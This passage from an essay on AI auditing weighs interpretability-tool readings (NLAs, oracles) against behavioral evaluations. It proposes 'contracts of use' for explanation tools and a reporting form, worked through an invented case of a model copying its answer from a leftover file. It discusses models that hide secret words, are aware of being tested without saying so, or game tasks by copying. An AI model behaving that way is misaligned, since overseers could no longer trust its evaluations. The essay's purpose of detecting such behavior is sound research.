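Anthropic most recently changed its overall risk assessment because of what its models did. In July, it reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low" instead, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It makes sense to give observed behavior more weight than the output of current explanation tools,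 given those tools' error rates.

Behavioral evaluations can share errors too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant. One reason it gives is that the evaluators were mostly from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An NLA that started as a copy of the target would do little to fix that particular problem.

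### Hypotheses or evidence

One view is that a tool's output is only a hypothesis until another method confirms it. After the calculator case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest getting ideas from the NLA and testing them with more resource-intensive methods. Karvonen and colleagues likewise say that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence". The main argument for this view is that false claims are as fluent as true ones, and nobody has measured how often claims about a model's thoughts are false. An auditor who already believes the tool may also look harder for confirmation than for counterevidence.

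The opposing view is that a validated reading is evidence in itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this position on awareness of testing. After their three experiments, they concluded that NLAs can detect awareness that the model doesn't express, and they plan to use the measure in future pre-release audits. Some internal states can't be checked any other way, so requiring outside confirmation would mean ignoring them. The confirming methods also produce errors. An attribution graph, for example, depends on SAE features whose labels may be wrong. By Bayes' rule, any report that is more common when a claim is true than when it is false should raise the claim's probability.

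The second view is right in principle. In the secret-word test, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right about 97% of the time when it named a listed word. Under the same conditions, an auditor could meet an 80% threshold with that report alone. No comparable figure exists for claims about intentions, and the best available test showed no benefit for claims about causes. For both kinds of claim, auditors should follow the first view for now. The choice of view hardly affects investigations, since a 10% chance is enough to start one under either, but it can determine whether a system card reports a claim as a finding.

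### Contracts of use

Users could more easily tell which view applies if each tool came with a statement of what it can do. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, propose that developers of explanation methods publish *contracts* specifying what people can and cannot trust an explanation for. They had older methods in mind, such as one that tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision from an algorithm. Nobody should rely on that method to reveal errors in the algorithm, because it comes with no guarantee that it will. Natarajan and colleagues also argue that criticism is less productive without contracts. Critics faulted two well-known methods for not giving users advice they could act on, although the inventors had never made clear whether that was the purpose.

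A contract for the Qwen3-8B oracle might read: "If the target model hides one of these 20 words, and you read layer 18 at the last ten tokens of a message like those in our test, a listed word in the oracle's answer is right about 97% of the time. We promise nothing about other words, a model's goals, or models without a secret." The conditions are as important as the percentage, which may be wrong without them.

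A workable rule is that anyone who uses a tool outside its contract, meaning for something it isn't claimed to do, has to do the testing that the contract doesn't cover. Natarajan and colleagues say that trusting a system in this way is always unwarranted, which is too strict for choosing what to investigate. Nobody had promised that an NLA would help to find malformed training data, but following up on its output was reasonable because the researchers could check the data. A contract also helps only if somebody can test whether the tool meets it. A promise to detect copied answers could satisfy that condition, unlike a promise to detect intentions.

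### A reporting form

A contract describes a tool in general, but readers of an audit also need to know how much evidence supports a particular claim. The form below is filled in for an invented case. A model solved a mathematics problem in a folder that contained a leftover answer file, and according to an NLA explanation, the model copied its answer from that file. Researchers had already measured the NLA's errors by putting wrong answers in similar files, which let them recognize copying.

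| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In transcript 212, the model copied its answer, 58, from the file instead of using its own calculation. |
| Kind of claim | Use: the file's contents helped to produce the answer. |
| Tool | NLA for this version of the model, at layer 40 and the token before the answer. |
| Transcript alone | The model opened the file, then wrote a calculation that also gives 58. Two readers couldn't tell which it had used. |
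| Error rates | The NLA reported copying in 160 of 200 transcripts with copying (80%) and 40 of 1,000 without it (4%). |
| Scorer | A language model decides whether an explanation claims copying. The error rates include its mistakes. |
| Recurrence | The claim appears in 17 of 20 repeated explanations and at 6 of 9 neighboring tokens. |
| Dependence on the activation | The claim appears in none of 20 explanations of an average activation. |
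| Overlap between checks | The 40 false alarms passed the last two checks about as often as true reports did, so these checks don't raise the probability. |
| Fit with the test | Same model version and type of problem, but the test problems were shorter. |
| Base rate | 2%. Changing the file changed the answer in 10 of 500 similar transcripts (95% interval 1% to 3.7%). |
| Probability | 29%, or 16% to 43% across that range of base rates. |
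| Decision to investigate | Yes. A miss costs nine times as much as a wasted rerun, so the threshold is 10%. |
| Decision to report copying as a finding | Not yet. A false accusation costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 80%. |
| Next step | Put a different answer in the file and rerun the problem 20 times. Report copying if the model's answer usually follows the file, and drop the claim if it never does. |
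| Not claimed | That the model meant to cheat or to conceal the copying. |
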